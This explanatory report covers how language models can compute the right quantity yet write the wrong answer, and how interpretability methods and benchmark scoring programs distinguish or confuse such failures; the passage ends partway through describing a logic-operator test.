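# When a Language Model Calculates Correctly but Writes the Wrong Answer: Computational and Representational Failures

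## How a language model turns a calculation into written text

A large language model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. When a question has a single right answer, such as a sum, a date or a count, the model can get it wrong in two ways. In a computational failure, the model never computes the correct quantity that the answer depends on. In a representational failure, it computes the correct quantity but does not write it correctly in the requested form. The two failures can look identical in the model's output, but they need different fixes. For example, improving a model's addition will not help if it already adds correctly but then names the wrong month.

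To tell computational failures from representational ones, researchers usually have to look inside the network, which requires access to its weights, the trained numbers that determine what it computes. Most of the internal evidence therefore comes from open models with up to about 72 billion weights, many released in 2024 and 2025. This evidence doesn't show that the strongest systems of late 2026 have the same limits.

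The answer to "What month is six months after August?" is February, because August is the eighth month, 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 is two past December. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave this question and similar ones to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. They put "Q:" before the question and "A:" on the next line, so that the natural continuation is the name of a month.

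### From the prompt to the hidden state

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, often with a space attached. The split differs from model to model, and rarer words break into several tokens. For example, a larger Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba studied in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

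The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B). At the start, the vector for "August" contains no information about the rest of the question. The network passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, 36 in Qwen3-8B and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and each layer adds something to every vector. The running total at a token position is the hidden state at that position, which much of the literature calls the residual stream.

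A layer makes two additions. In slightly simplified notation, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as:

x_mid = x + Attention(x and the hidden states at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

Attention moves information from one position to another, while the feed-forward network (FFN) works on one position at a time. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, the position of "August" can take in information from "six", which comes before it, but not the reverse. The last position, at the end of "A:", can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the answer from there. Anything the network works out about the months must reach the hidden state at that position to affect the next token.

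### From the hidden state to a token

After the last layer, a single matrix turns the hidden state into scores. This matrix is the output head, and it has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of a token v is its logit:

logit(v) = w_v · h

Here h is the final hidden state and w_v is the row that belongs to v. The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies each number in the row by the number in the same position in the hidden state, then adds the products. For vectors of a given length, the result is largest when the hidden state points the same way as the row, and it is zero when the two are at right angles. Many models use the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output. The textbook chapter *Transformers* describes this as the more common practice.

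A hidden state can contain a number that a researcher could measure but that has no direct effect on which month scores highest. In an invented example, suppose a hidden state had only three entries, h = (2, 1, 14), with the sum of the months in third place. Let the row for "February" be (1, 0.5, 0) and the row for "March" be (0.5, 1, 0). Then "February" scores 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 and "March" scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so "February" scores higher. Changing the 14 to 15 would leave both scores the same, because both rows have a zero in third place. Real rows have thousands of entries, and a quantity usually spreads across many of them, but it still has no direct effect on the scores if it lies along a direction at right angles to the rows being compared.

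Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the logit is a sum, apart from a rescaling step at the end. Ferrando and colleagues split this sum into the amounts that each attention and feed-forward component contributes for or against a token such as "February".

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to one and keep the same order as the logits. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of only four words, which might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

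The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the one with the highest probability and so writes "all" every time in the toy case. Most systems instead sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling would write "all" 44 per cent of the time and one of the other three words the rest of the time. This makes errors harder to study, since a wrong month might be just an unlucky draw, whereas under greedy decoding a wrong token must have had the highest score. Under either rule, software can first block tokens that would break a required format, a technique called constrained decoding.

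### Answering at once and reasoning in writing

The software appends each new token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Each run produces one token, as Lincroft and colleagues explain, and uses only the weights and the text so far.

This makes answering directly harder than writing out the steps. If the first token after "A:" has to be the month, the model must find August's number, add six, wrap around past December and convert the result to a name, all within the hidden states of its layers, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 32. If the model instead writes "August is month 8. 8 + 6 = 14. 14 − 12 = 2. The answer is February.", the number 14 is already in the text when the model has to subtract 12. Later runs take it in at the first layer like any other token, and have all the layers available for the remaining steps.

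Written-out reasoning lets a model store intermediate results as text. Garcia suggests that this helps with counting because a single pass fails to carry a running tally through to the output head, and the written steps move that tally outside the network. Garcia did not test this interpretation directly. A model that writes out its steps can still give the wrong answer, for example by writing 14 and then "March". But anyone can see the written 14, whereas finding a 14 in the hidden state takes an experiment.

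### Four places where the answer can go wrong

A benchmark answer goes through four stages. The model works out a quantity, converts it to the requested form and outputs it as tokens, and then a scoring program reads the result. The failures below are invented, but each could happen with the August question.

| Stage | What should happen | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the quantity | 6 + 8 gives 14 | The model arrives at 13, converts it correctly and writes "January" |
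| Converting it to the requested form | 14 becomes February | The model arrives at 14, turns it into March and writes "March" |
| Emitting tokens | "February" gets the highest logit | The hidden state carries February, but "August" gets a higher logit and the model writes "August" |
| Being read by a scoring program | The program accepts "February" | The model writes "Feb." and the program, which accepts only the exact string "February", marks it wrong |

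"January" is the computational failure here. "March" and "August" are representational failures, because the model had the right quantity internally but wrote the wrong month. Rejecting "Feb." is a measurement error, at least when the prompt asked only which month it was.

Scoring rules in real experiments can be crude. For some of the counting tests, Garcia let the model generate up to eight tokens and took the first integer as its answer. That works well when the reply is "5". But if the same rule were applied to a version of the August question that asks for the month's number, a reply beginning "8 + 6 = 14" would be scored as 8, whatever came after it.

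The four stages are a way to classify errors, and a network need not carry out the first two as separate steps. It could in principle go from "six" and "August" to February without computing 14, although Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 before it names a month. The written answer also doesn't show which stage failed. A model could write "March" because it got 14 and converted it to the wrong month, or because it got 15 and converted that correctly.

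### Three ways to look inside

Researchers have three main tools for finding out what a hidden state contains and whether it matters.

A linear probe is a simple regression or classifier trained to read a quantity from hidden states. For the months task, a researcher would run the model on many prompts, record the hidden state at the last position, fit a formula that predicts the sum from the recorded numbers, and test the formula on prompts left out of the fitting. If it predicts those sums well, the hidden state carries information about the sum. This is evidence of correlation, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, early work largely assumed that it did. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which other methods then have to confirm.

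The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output head to the hidden state at an earlier layer to see which token would score highest if the remaining layers added nothing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the technique to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the hidden state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20. The lens is also observational, so its evidence is correlational, and it detects only information that already aligns with the rows of the output head. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at a middle layer. A quantity that later layers use may never rank near the top, and a probe may find a number that the lens misses.

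Activation patching is an intervention described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its internal values. They then run it on a second prompt, overwrite some of its internal values with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. Feucht and colleagues did this with pairs such as "six months after October" and "two months after April". They copied only eight dimensions of the hidden state, which an optimisation procedure had selected as carrying the starting month. If those dimensions do carry it, the second prompt should now produce December, two months after October, instead of June. At layer 18 the patch produced the predicted month in 93.4 per cent of test pairs, all drawn from prompts that the model answers correctly.

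A result like that is stronger evidence than a good probe score because changing the hidden state changed the answer, but it holds only for the kind of prompts tested. Copying values from a run that works into one that fails tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the behaviour depends on them. A null result is weaker evidence, since patching a single site can miss components that matter. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses this limitation mathematically. In the simplest case, described by Heimersheim and Nanda, the answer needs two components to be right at once. Restoring either of them alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who patches one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

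## What separates a computational failure from a representational one

We can define the two failures exactly using an intermediate quantity q and a conversion f, where f(q) is the right answer. In the August question, q can be the sum, 14. The conversion f subtracts 12 as many times as needed to reach a number from 1 to 12, then gives the name of that month, so f(14) = February.

A wrong answer is a computational failure if no state of the model carries q, and a representational failure if some state carries q but the output is not f(q). A state can be the hidden state at any layer and token position, or text the model has already written.

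Having the ingredients of q is clearly not enough for a state to carry q, though how much evidence it takes to show that a state does carry q is a hard question. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested models on questions such as what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing, and examined failures where the model could supply each fact separately. In 88 of the 181 failures that the study classed as genuine, the model put the dates in the wrong order or mixed up the boundaries of the interval. If q is the interval, a model that has both dates but orders them wrongly has never formed q, so the failure is computational.

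Carrying q also comes in degrees. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small recurrent networks of about 40,000 weights each to sort puzzle boards into three categories based on the sum of some of the numbers on each board. These are not language models, but the correct sum is known for every board. Tsiokos distinguishes five meanings of "the network knows the sum": a probe can recover the sum, the network computes it exactly, the sum reaches the part of the network that makes the prediction, it survives further training, and the prediction is reliable.

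A network can receive exactly the right q and still get f wrong, because the form of the input also matters. When Tsiokos supplied the exact sums with a separate input for each possible value, the networks from three training runs misclassified 0, 0 and 2 of 24,435 boards. When the same sums were supplied as plain numbers, the errors rose to 317, 121 and 10.

### Kinds of representational failure

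In a conversion failure, the model does not turn q correctly into the requested notation, unit or name, as when 14 becomes March. In a readout failure, q is present in the hidden state but does not determine which token scores highest. Garcia describes a clear case in Qwen3-8B. A probe can recover a count almost perfectly from the hidden states, but the direction that encodes it is nearly at right angles to the output head's rows for the digits.

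A researcher can in principle tell the two failures apart by intervening on the hidden state, for example by changing the 14 to 15. If the written month changes too, the model is using q and the fault is in f. If the month stays the same, q has no influence on the output and the fault is a readout failure.

A format violation is an output that breaks the requested form, such as "14" when the prompt asked for the name of a month. It counts as a representational failure only if the model computed the right quantity. If the model computes 13 instead of 14 and writes "13", it has made a computational error and also broken the format.

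Parser rejection is different because the evaluator makes the error. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) asked five open models for a final line with a number and a unit, without saying how to write the number. The scoring program accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10^4. For each model, a fixed rewriting rule recovered between 638 and 991 correct answers that the program had rejected, out of 1,000 problems with inputs in scientific notation.

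Studies don't always distinguish parser rejection from format violations. *Composition Collapse* puts a further 70 failures in a single class of scoring or format artefacts, where the reasoning was largely correct but the final answer was malformed or mis-scored. Malformed XML would be a problem for any software that uses the answer, whereas a mis-scored answer only needs a better scoring program.

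### Other names for the same distinction

The literature has no settled terms for these failures, and one existing pair is nearly the reverse of the pair used here. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses "representation failure" when the count is missing inside the model, and "routing failure" when the count is present but something blocks it on the way to the output. In this report's terms, the first is a computational failure and the second is a kind of representational failure. The terms conflict because "representation" can mean either the model's internal encoding of a quantity or the notation in which it writes the quantity. Here, "representational" always refers to the written form of the answer.

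Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether a proposed answer to a planning problem was valid, and compared its predictions with the model's own verdicts. They call a case "latent absent" when both are wrong and an "externalization failure" when only the model's verdict is wrong. Externalization failures made up 32.0 per cent of samples and latent-absent cases 18.0 per cent. These shares call for some caution because the probe was right only 66 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. Some of its correct predictions must have been lucky, and when the model's verdict was wrong, a lucky prediction would be counted as an externalization failure that may not be real.

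The closest formal parallel to q and f comes from translation. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, gave two models words in Spanish, Hindi or Telugu and asked for equivalents in 36 languages. Here q is the concept and f is the step that puts it into the target language. They used the logit lens to see what earlier layers would have written, and counted the concept as found if any of those layers gave a correct word in any language except the source language. For each word they defined a translation loss:

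translation loss = (1 if an earlier layer was right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the final answer was right, otherwise 0)

The share of failures that arose in translation is the number of wrong final answers for which an earlier layer had the concept, divided by the total number of wrong final answers. For example, if 200 final answers are wrong and an earlier layer had the concept for 120 of them, the share is 60 per cent. The share was more than half for 65 per cent of language pairs in Aya-23-8B and 78 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This measure can overstate the share, because it counts a concept as found even if it appears in only one layer and one language. It can also miss concepts that the lens fails to detect.

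In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) classify errors from the written answer alone. They separate arithmetic errors from formatting errors, in which the value is right but the number does not follow the required conventions. These correspond roughly to computational and representational failures, respectively.

| Source | The right quantity is missing | The right quantity is there, but the output is wrong |
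|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | Representation failure | Routing failure |
| Huang and colleagues | Latent absent | Externalization failure |
| Bafna and colleagues | Task-solving failure | Translation failure |
| Reddy and colleagues | Arithmetic error | Formatting error |

The match is loosest for arithmetic errors, since a wrong value on the page can also come from a bad conversion.

### Hard cases

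Suppose a model answers the August question with "14". The answer contains q but is not February, so the failure is representational. It is a conversion failure because the model never applied f, and also a format violation because the question asked for a month.

If the model writes "March" instead, we can tell only from its hidden states whether the failure is computational or representational. Feucht and colleagues took months questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers wrongly, such as twenty months after October, and copied the part of the hidden state that should contain the sum into a plain addition prompt. The model wrote the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of these interventions. The other 37 per cent are not necessarily computational failures, because the same kind of patch produced the expected sum in only a little over 60 per cent of months examples overall.

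A correct result in the wrong numeral script is easier to classify. One of the prompts from Reddy and colleagues gives a division problem in Chinese numerals, 3,826,995 divided by 549,207, with the answer to be rounded to a whole number and written in the same script. The expected answer is 七. If a model writes "7", a reader can tell without a probe that it has the right q but has not applied f.

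A wrong value in the same test is harder to interpret, because the model may have misread the question. Llama-3.3-70B correctly named the script of numerals written in Osmanya, which is used for Somali, 13 per cent of the time. A failure is representational only if the model has trouble with the notation of the answer. If it misreads the numbers it has to add, it never forms the right sum, so the failure is computational even though unfamiliar notation caused it.

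A failed unit conversion can be hard to notice because the number looks correct. Atta-Duncan asked Mistral Small 4 for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model wrote that 11 × 330 = 3630 centimetres, then gave its final answer as 3630 metres instead of 36.3. Here q is the length of 3630 centimetres, and f has to divide the number by 100 as well as change the unit, but the model changed only the unit. This is also a silent error, an output in the required format with a wrong value, so a program that checks only the format would accept it.

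Most of Mistral's answers to such questions were too short to show any working. Of the 301 that were wrong, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. That pattern fits a skipped unit conversion, but the output alone can't show that the model ever calculated the right length.

In a last difficult case, the correct quantity q is present at one token position but never reaches the position that writes the answer. This is a representational failure because some state carries q, and a readout failure because q does not determine the top-scoring token. But the fault is in attention, not the output head, and a new output head could not recover q because q never reaches the answer position.

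Tsiokos built a simple version of this problem by giving networks a second output, trained to produce the sums but not connected to the prediction. In three runs, these networks misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When Tsiokos connected the second output to the prediction and trained both together, the misreads fell to 117, 43 and 39. The sums had been largely available before the outputs were connected, and part of the problem was that the networks could not use them for the prediction. Garcia's counting case differs because a probe can also read the count at the last position, from layer 2 onwards.

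### The objection that conversion is also computation

The main objection to the distinction is that f is itself a computation. Turning 14 into February takes a subtraction and a lookup, and the network has no dedicated components for these steps, only the layers that also do the addition. Feucht and colleagues found that, for shifts of up to one full cycle, most of Llama-3.1-8B's errors come from questions where the answer wraps around, which are the questions where f involves arithmetic. They did not study how the later layers carry out the conversion.

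Whether an error counts as computational or representational therefore depends on the choice of q. If q is 2, the number of the month after the subtraction, then a model that reaches 14 but gets no further has never formed q, and the same mistake is computational. If q were the question itself and f the entire task, every error would be representational, because the model always has the question.

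The distinction is relative to a named q, as the objection says. The claim "this is a representational failure" is incomplete without a qualifier such as "with respect to the sum". Experimenters should therefore name q before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever q supports the conclusion they want.

But the choice of intermediate quantity need not be arbitrary, since a network may compute one and not another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a months question, the model tended to answer February. Across such patches, it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary months questions correctly. So this model does compute 14 as a step towards its answer, and its later layers can convert a sum taken from another prompt into a month.

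Other tasks may have no such stage. Huang and colleagues call a case "spurious" when the probe is wrong but the model's verdict is right. Some of these cases may be due to luck or a weak probe, but a model could also reach the right answer without forming the q the researcher had in mind. When that method fails, the failure counts as computational under the definition, but this classification gives little information about what went wrong.

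The more practical reply is that the distinction predicts which repairs will work. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) builds a formal test on this idea. Researchers replace or modify what happens at one stage, let the rest of the process run, and compare error rates:

Δ = error rate without the intervention − error rate with it

The system is "sensitive" to the intervention if Δ is not zero. Sensitivity alone does not identify the cause of an error, because writing the correct answer into the last layer would remove any error. For the August question, it would be more informative to supply q and f separately. If the prompt states that the sum is 14 and the model still writes "March", the error is in f. If the prompt instead gives a table matching 13 with January, 14 with February and so on, and the errors disappear, the model must have had the sum.

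The same approach can divide a calculation into smaller steps. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) trained very small models on two-digit addition and found that they failed on three-digit sums, even though two-digit addition already covers every combination of digits and carry. Once the models handled carrying better, a different step became the obstacle, a change that a single accuracy score would not have shown.

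### What each diagnosis predicts

The table sets out what should happen under four common remedies. A token mask here means constrained decoding.

| Diagnosis | A different answer format | A few worked examples | A token mask | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational failure | No help, unless it leaves room to write out steps | Help only if they teach the calculation | Valid form, wrong value | Should practise the calculation |
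| Conversion failure | Asking for q itself gives the right answer | Help by showing f | Valid form, wrong value | Should practise f |
| Readout failure | Helps if the new format avoids the obstacle | Hard to predict | Helps only if the right token already leads the permitted ones | Should change the output head or how attention moves information |
| Format violation with the right quantity | Accepting the model's own format is enough | Help by showing the form | Often enough | Should practise the form |

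The prediction about a different format is least precise for readout failures, because the effect of changing the format depends on what blocks the readout. In Venkatesh's counting experiments, separating the words with commas instead of spaces let Llama-3.2-3B answer correctly but not Llama-3.2-1B, although a probe could read the count in both models.

The best evidence on worked examples comes from Reddy and colleagues, who varied the decimal marker and the digit-group separator. They used regression to estimate how each condition changed the log-odds of a correct answer. Compared with accepting any format, requiring the question's format lowered the log-odds by 0.793. Describing the format in words reduced this deficit to 0.075, and giving two worked examples turned it into a gain of 1.694, which multiplies the odds by about 5.4.

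That gain is larger than a pure formatting problem would allow. Fixing the notation of the answer should at best restore the accuracy models reach when answers in any format are accepted, but the examples raised accuracy above that level. The examples probably also helped the models read the numbers in the question, and so repaired some computational failures.

Garcia tested the other two remedies on Qwen3-8B. When the model could choose from its whole vocabulary, its top-scoring next token was never the correct count. Restricting the choice to the nine digits raised accuracy to 13.7 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for random guessing. We would expect this from a readout failure, since the restriction removes competing tokens but doesn't change the ranking of those that remain.

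Garcia then retrained only the nine digit rows of the output head. Accuracy rose to 60.7 per cent when the model had to choose a digit, but stayed at 0 per cent when it could write freely. With both the retrained rows and a mask, accuracy in generated text reached 59.2 per cent. Changing these rows can't alter the hidden state they act on, so the gain must come from information already in that state.

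A larger intervention trained 7.67 million added weights in the attention components and raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1 per cent. It repaired the failure more effectively, but it is weaker evidence for the diagnosis because so many new weights might also have taught the model a new way to count.

The content of the training also mattered. When Garcia trained the digit rows on counting examples, counting accuracy rose from 24.5 to 51.5 per cent, but training them on sums such as 3 + 4 = 7 lowered it to 18.0 per cent. More arithmetic practice did not help because the model already had the count and had trouble writing it down.

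Training on final answers alone can damage a calculation that works. Tsiokos took three networks that computed the sum correctly for all 1,555 possible inputs and trained them further on the prediction only. After a single update with a standard training method, the networks were still correct on 393, 5 and 518 of those inputs. When Tsiokos stopped the prediction error from changing the part that computed the sums, all 1,555 stayed correct.

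## Right value, wrong notation: what the output alone can show

Some representational failures are visible in the answer itself, as when a model writes the correct number in the wrong script. Researchers can test for these failures without inspecting a model's weights, so the evidence here includes closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A major limitation is that a wrong value can come from either a computational or a representational failure, and the output alone doesn't show which.

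### Unfamiliar digits and separators

Reddy and colleagues started from 336 arithmetic expressions, with numbers of one to eight digits. In one experiment, they rewrote the digits in each of 20 other scripts, ranging from Perso-Arabic, which made up about 12 per cent of the digits in samples of public training text, to Osmanya, which did not appear in those samples. In the other, they kept the digits 0 to 9 and changed the punctuation, so that 922,436.38 became 922.436,38 or 9,22,436.38. They instructed the model to reply with only the answer and, in the script experiment, to use the script of the question.

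Most of the smaller models in the test could hardly read the scripts, so the main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, all released in 2024 or 2025. When the digits changed from Western to another script, accuracy fell by about 66 to 87 per cent on average, depending on the model, and Gemini scored lowest.

Telling the models the name of the script made no noticeable difference. In a regression, translating the operation ("divided by") into a language that uses the script multiplied the odds of a right answer (its chance divided by the chance of a wrong one) by about 1.4. The largest gain, a factor of about 1.8, came from a prompt entirely in that language with a table of digits that listed pairs such as 七:7.

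Neither comes close to making up the loss. In the same regression, Perso-Arabic digits, which lowered the odds least, multiplied them by 0.28, and Chinese numerals multiplied them by 0.03. Even with the digit table, the odds for Perso-Arabic would be about half those for Western digits (0.28 × 1.8 ≈ 0.5). Some scripts also need more tokens, and each additional token per digit lowered the odds by a further 18 per cent. The regression leaves out Gemini and five scripts in which accuracy was often zero, so it probably understates how much unfamiliar digits reduce accuracy.

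Changing only the punctuation was costly too. The table compares each convention with the American one, 922,436.38.

| Convention | Example | Odds of a right answer, relative to the American convention |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal comma, full stops between groups | 922.436,38 | × 0.10 |
| Decimal comma, spaces between groups | 922 436,38 | × 0.23 |
| Indian grouping | 9,22,436.38 | × 0.26 |
| Decimal comma, apostrophes between groups | 922'436,38 | × 0.28 |
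| Decimal point, spaces between groups | 922 436.38 | × 0.37 |

On the same scale, requiring the model to answer in the question's format multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.45, while requiring the format and giving two worked examples multiplied them by 5.4. If a model gets 80 per cent right when any format will do (odds of 4 to 1), the requirement alone would lower its score to about 64 per cent, and the requirement with worked examples would raise it to about 96 per cent.

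Reddy and colleagues classified failures as arithmetic errors, formatting errors, failures to follow other instructions (such as rounding), or missing answers. They chart the share of each but give no counts. They report that worked examples almost eliminated Gemini's formatting errors and left mainly arithmetic ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, however, made mostly arithmetic errors in the hardest convention. Because examples improved performance, Reddy and colleagues infer that much of the failure without examples reflects missing context about the format rather than an inability to compute. Their error classes support that inference better for Gemini than for the other two models.

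### Reading the question or writing the answer

What this classification counts as an arithmetic error may come from misreading a number before adding it. When the full stop separates thousands and the comma marks the decimal, 922.436,38 + 4.359 equals 926.795,38. A model that reads 4.359 the American way, as a little over four, adds the wrong number.

The script experiment can't separate the two sources of loss because its prompts asked for the answer in the same script as the question. The digit table can't separate them either, since a model could use it to read the question or to write the answer.

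A separate test suggests that reading the digits is not the main obstacle. Reddy and colleagues asked the models to convert 30 numbers from each script into Western digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes in 18 of the 20 scripts, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B made none in 16. The models can evidently read most of the digits, yet their accuracy at arithmetic fell sharply. They may be unable to calculate with these digits without first writing them in Western form, which would be a computational failure. Or they may calculate correctly but fail to write the result in the script, which would be a representational failure. An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking questions in the script and requesting answers in Western digits, then asking in Western digits and requesting answers in the script.

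The punctuation experiment comes closer to such a test, because one of its conditions accepted answers in any format. In its regression, the question's convention has a larger effect (0.10 to 0.37) than the requirement on the answer's format (0.45). The comparison is rough, since the estimate for each convention averages over prompts with and without that requirement, but it suggests that a good part of the loss comes from the question.

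*KhatianDoc* (2026), a test on Bengali land records, also provides direct evidence of problems on the output side. GPT-4o Mini wrote Western digits on 97 of 107 documents, although the prompt and the reference answers used Bengali digits. The scoring program compared exact strings, so it marked all of these numbers wrong regardless of their value.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite error. A translation model was allowed to use native digits in Hindi prose but had to keep Western digits in code, equations and web addresses, where it sometimes wrote Hindi digits instead. Translation requires no arithmetic, so these are errors of notation only. Removing a closing instruction that stressed native digits reduced the violations from 1,012 to 607 without changing how often the model used native digits in prose.

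### When the scoring program is at fault

Evaluators choose whether to require an exact match, and doing so can make a correct answer look wrong. Atta-Duncan measured how large this effect can be, using 3,600 word problems from six templates, such as adding volumes or finding the total length of several boards. Each problem appears once in a plain form, and a further 5,000 prompts restate some of the problems with the same quantities in another notation. There are 1,000 of these prompts for each of five kinds of change: between decimals and fractions, between percentages and decimals, from digits to words, from ordinary to scientific notation, and from one unit to a smaller one.

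Atta-Duncan first scored the answers with the strict parser described earlier, then applied a fixed audit to those the parser rejected. The audit rewrote scientific notation in the form the parser accepts, removed bold and italic marks, and ignored capitalisation in the word FINAL, which had to introduce the answer. Atta-Duncan then ran the same parser again. The audit changes only how a number is written, so it can't turn a wrong number into a right one.

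The table shows the share of correct answers to the 1,000 prompts in scientific notation. The two Qwen3.5-9B rows show the same model with its weights stored at different precisions.

| Model | Strict parser | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 14.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 22.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% |

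The parser caused nearly all of the apparent collapse. The questions contained numbers such as 8.23 × 10^3, and the models often answered in the same notation. After the audit, Mistral Small 4 scored the same as it did on these problems in ordinary digits. Most of the remaining errors in the two Qwen3.5-9B runs came from a length limit, which cut off 85 responses in one run and 110 in the other. Without those responses, both runs score above 98 per cent.

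With the parser's errors removed, this test also isolates the effect of the question's notation, because the instruction about the answer stayed the same. Writing small numbers as words made almost no difference. Fractions lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points in four of the five systems and did not affect GPT-OSS-20B. These losses are much smaller than those in unfamiliar scripts, but fractions are also far more familiar.

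A parsing error can look like a scientific finding. In a synthetic test in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the parser rejected correct answers that ended with a source marker, which the prompt had requested, because it treated the marker as part of the answer. It accepted 154 of 400 answers without a misleading hint and none of 400 with it, so the hint seemed to make the model answer incorrectly every time. When the marker was deleted, all 800 answers were correct. The hint had affected only how often the marker appeared.

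*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the programs that score answers during training, reports an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5 per cent were correct. Most of these correct responses differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation. On mathematics, rule-based scoring programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7 and 14 per cent of correct ones.

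These rejections can also distort comparisons between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a pattern-matching program failed to parse an answer from 97.6 per cent of EuroLLM-1.7B's responses and from practically none of the 9-billion-weight version's. Their scores under that program would be a poor guide to which model knows more science.

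Looser rules for extracting answers can also miss correct ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored one set of outputs in three ways. It counted 1,159 correct answers using the marked final answer and 1,192 using the last number in the response. A third, more permissive rule gave only 720, because its patterns also matched numbers in the middle of the working.

Sometimes an evaluator has good reason to reject a correct number. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total and give it between answer tags with no working. About a tenth of responses broke the format. Qwen3-8B broke it more often, by writing the whole sum inside the tags, as in 39 + 51 = 90. A lenient parser could accept the 90, but writing out the sum gave the model extra steps, and the test was meant to measure what models can add without them.

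Careful evaluators can keep such errors rare. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. When its parser detected a formatting error, it prompted the model to restate the answer. A language model also judged each answer, and people reviewed every disagreement between this judge and the parser, which occurred on fewer than 1 per cent of answers. In August 2026 the team replaced the original parser with one based on a language model.

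### Wrong values in an accepted format

Atta-Duncan's audit did not repair Mistral Small 4's errors with units. Mistral scored 69.9 per cent when the question gave quantities in a smaller unit than the answer required, and 98.0 per cent on the same 1,000 problems without the change of unit. The other four systems scored at least 97.1 per cent even with the change.

The question about the 11 boards comes from this set. Of the 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten, 70 were off by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000. The test's conversions use only those two factors, so a skipped conversion could explain these 169 errors. The remaining 96 were off by a factor of 10, so Mistral must have done something else there, such as dividing by the wrong power of ten.

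The errors were also concentrated in certain templates. Mistral scored 44.3 per cent on repeated lengths, like the boards, and 61.0 per cent on fractions of a capacity, but 93.5 per cent on differences between distances and 98.0 per cent on sums of volumes. Adding volumes also requires converting millilitres to litres, so Mistral can convert units, but reliably only in some problems.

When an answer shows no working, the mistake may also have come before the multiplication. Mistral might have converted the length of one board incorrectly and multiplied the result. In that case it would never have computed the correct total in any form, and the failure would be computational.

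### Correct steps followed by the wrong answer

A model's written working can show the correct value. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) report cases in which a model worked out a logic problem correctly and then gave the opposite answer.

Rao and colleagues' Novel Operator Test uses nine logical operators, each a rule that turns two true-or-false values into one. Four are standard, such as AND. Four are real operators under invented names, such as TARN, which gives True only when both inputs are False. The ninth, ZENT, is an invented name for the familiar "exclusive or", which gives True when its inputs differ. Each prompt lists the operator's result for every pair of inputs, assigns values to some variables, and gives a chain to evaluate, such as ((A ZENT B) ZENT C) ZENT D. If A, B and D are True and C is False, the three steps give False, False and True.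 This chain has depth 3 because it applies the operator three times. They generated 50 problems for each operator at each depth from 1 to 10.

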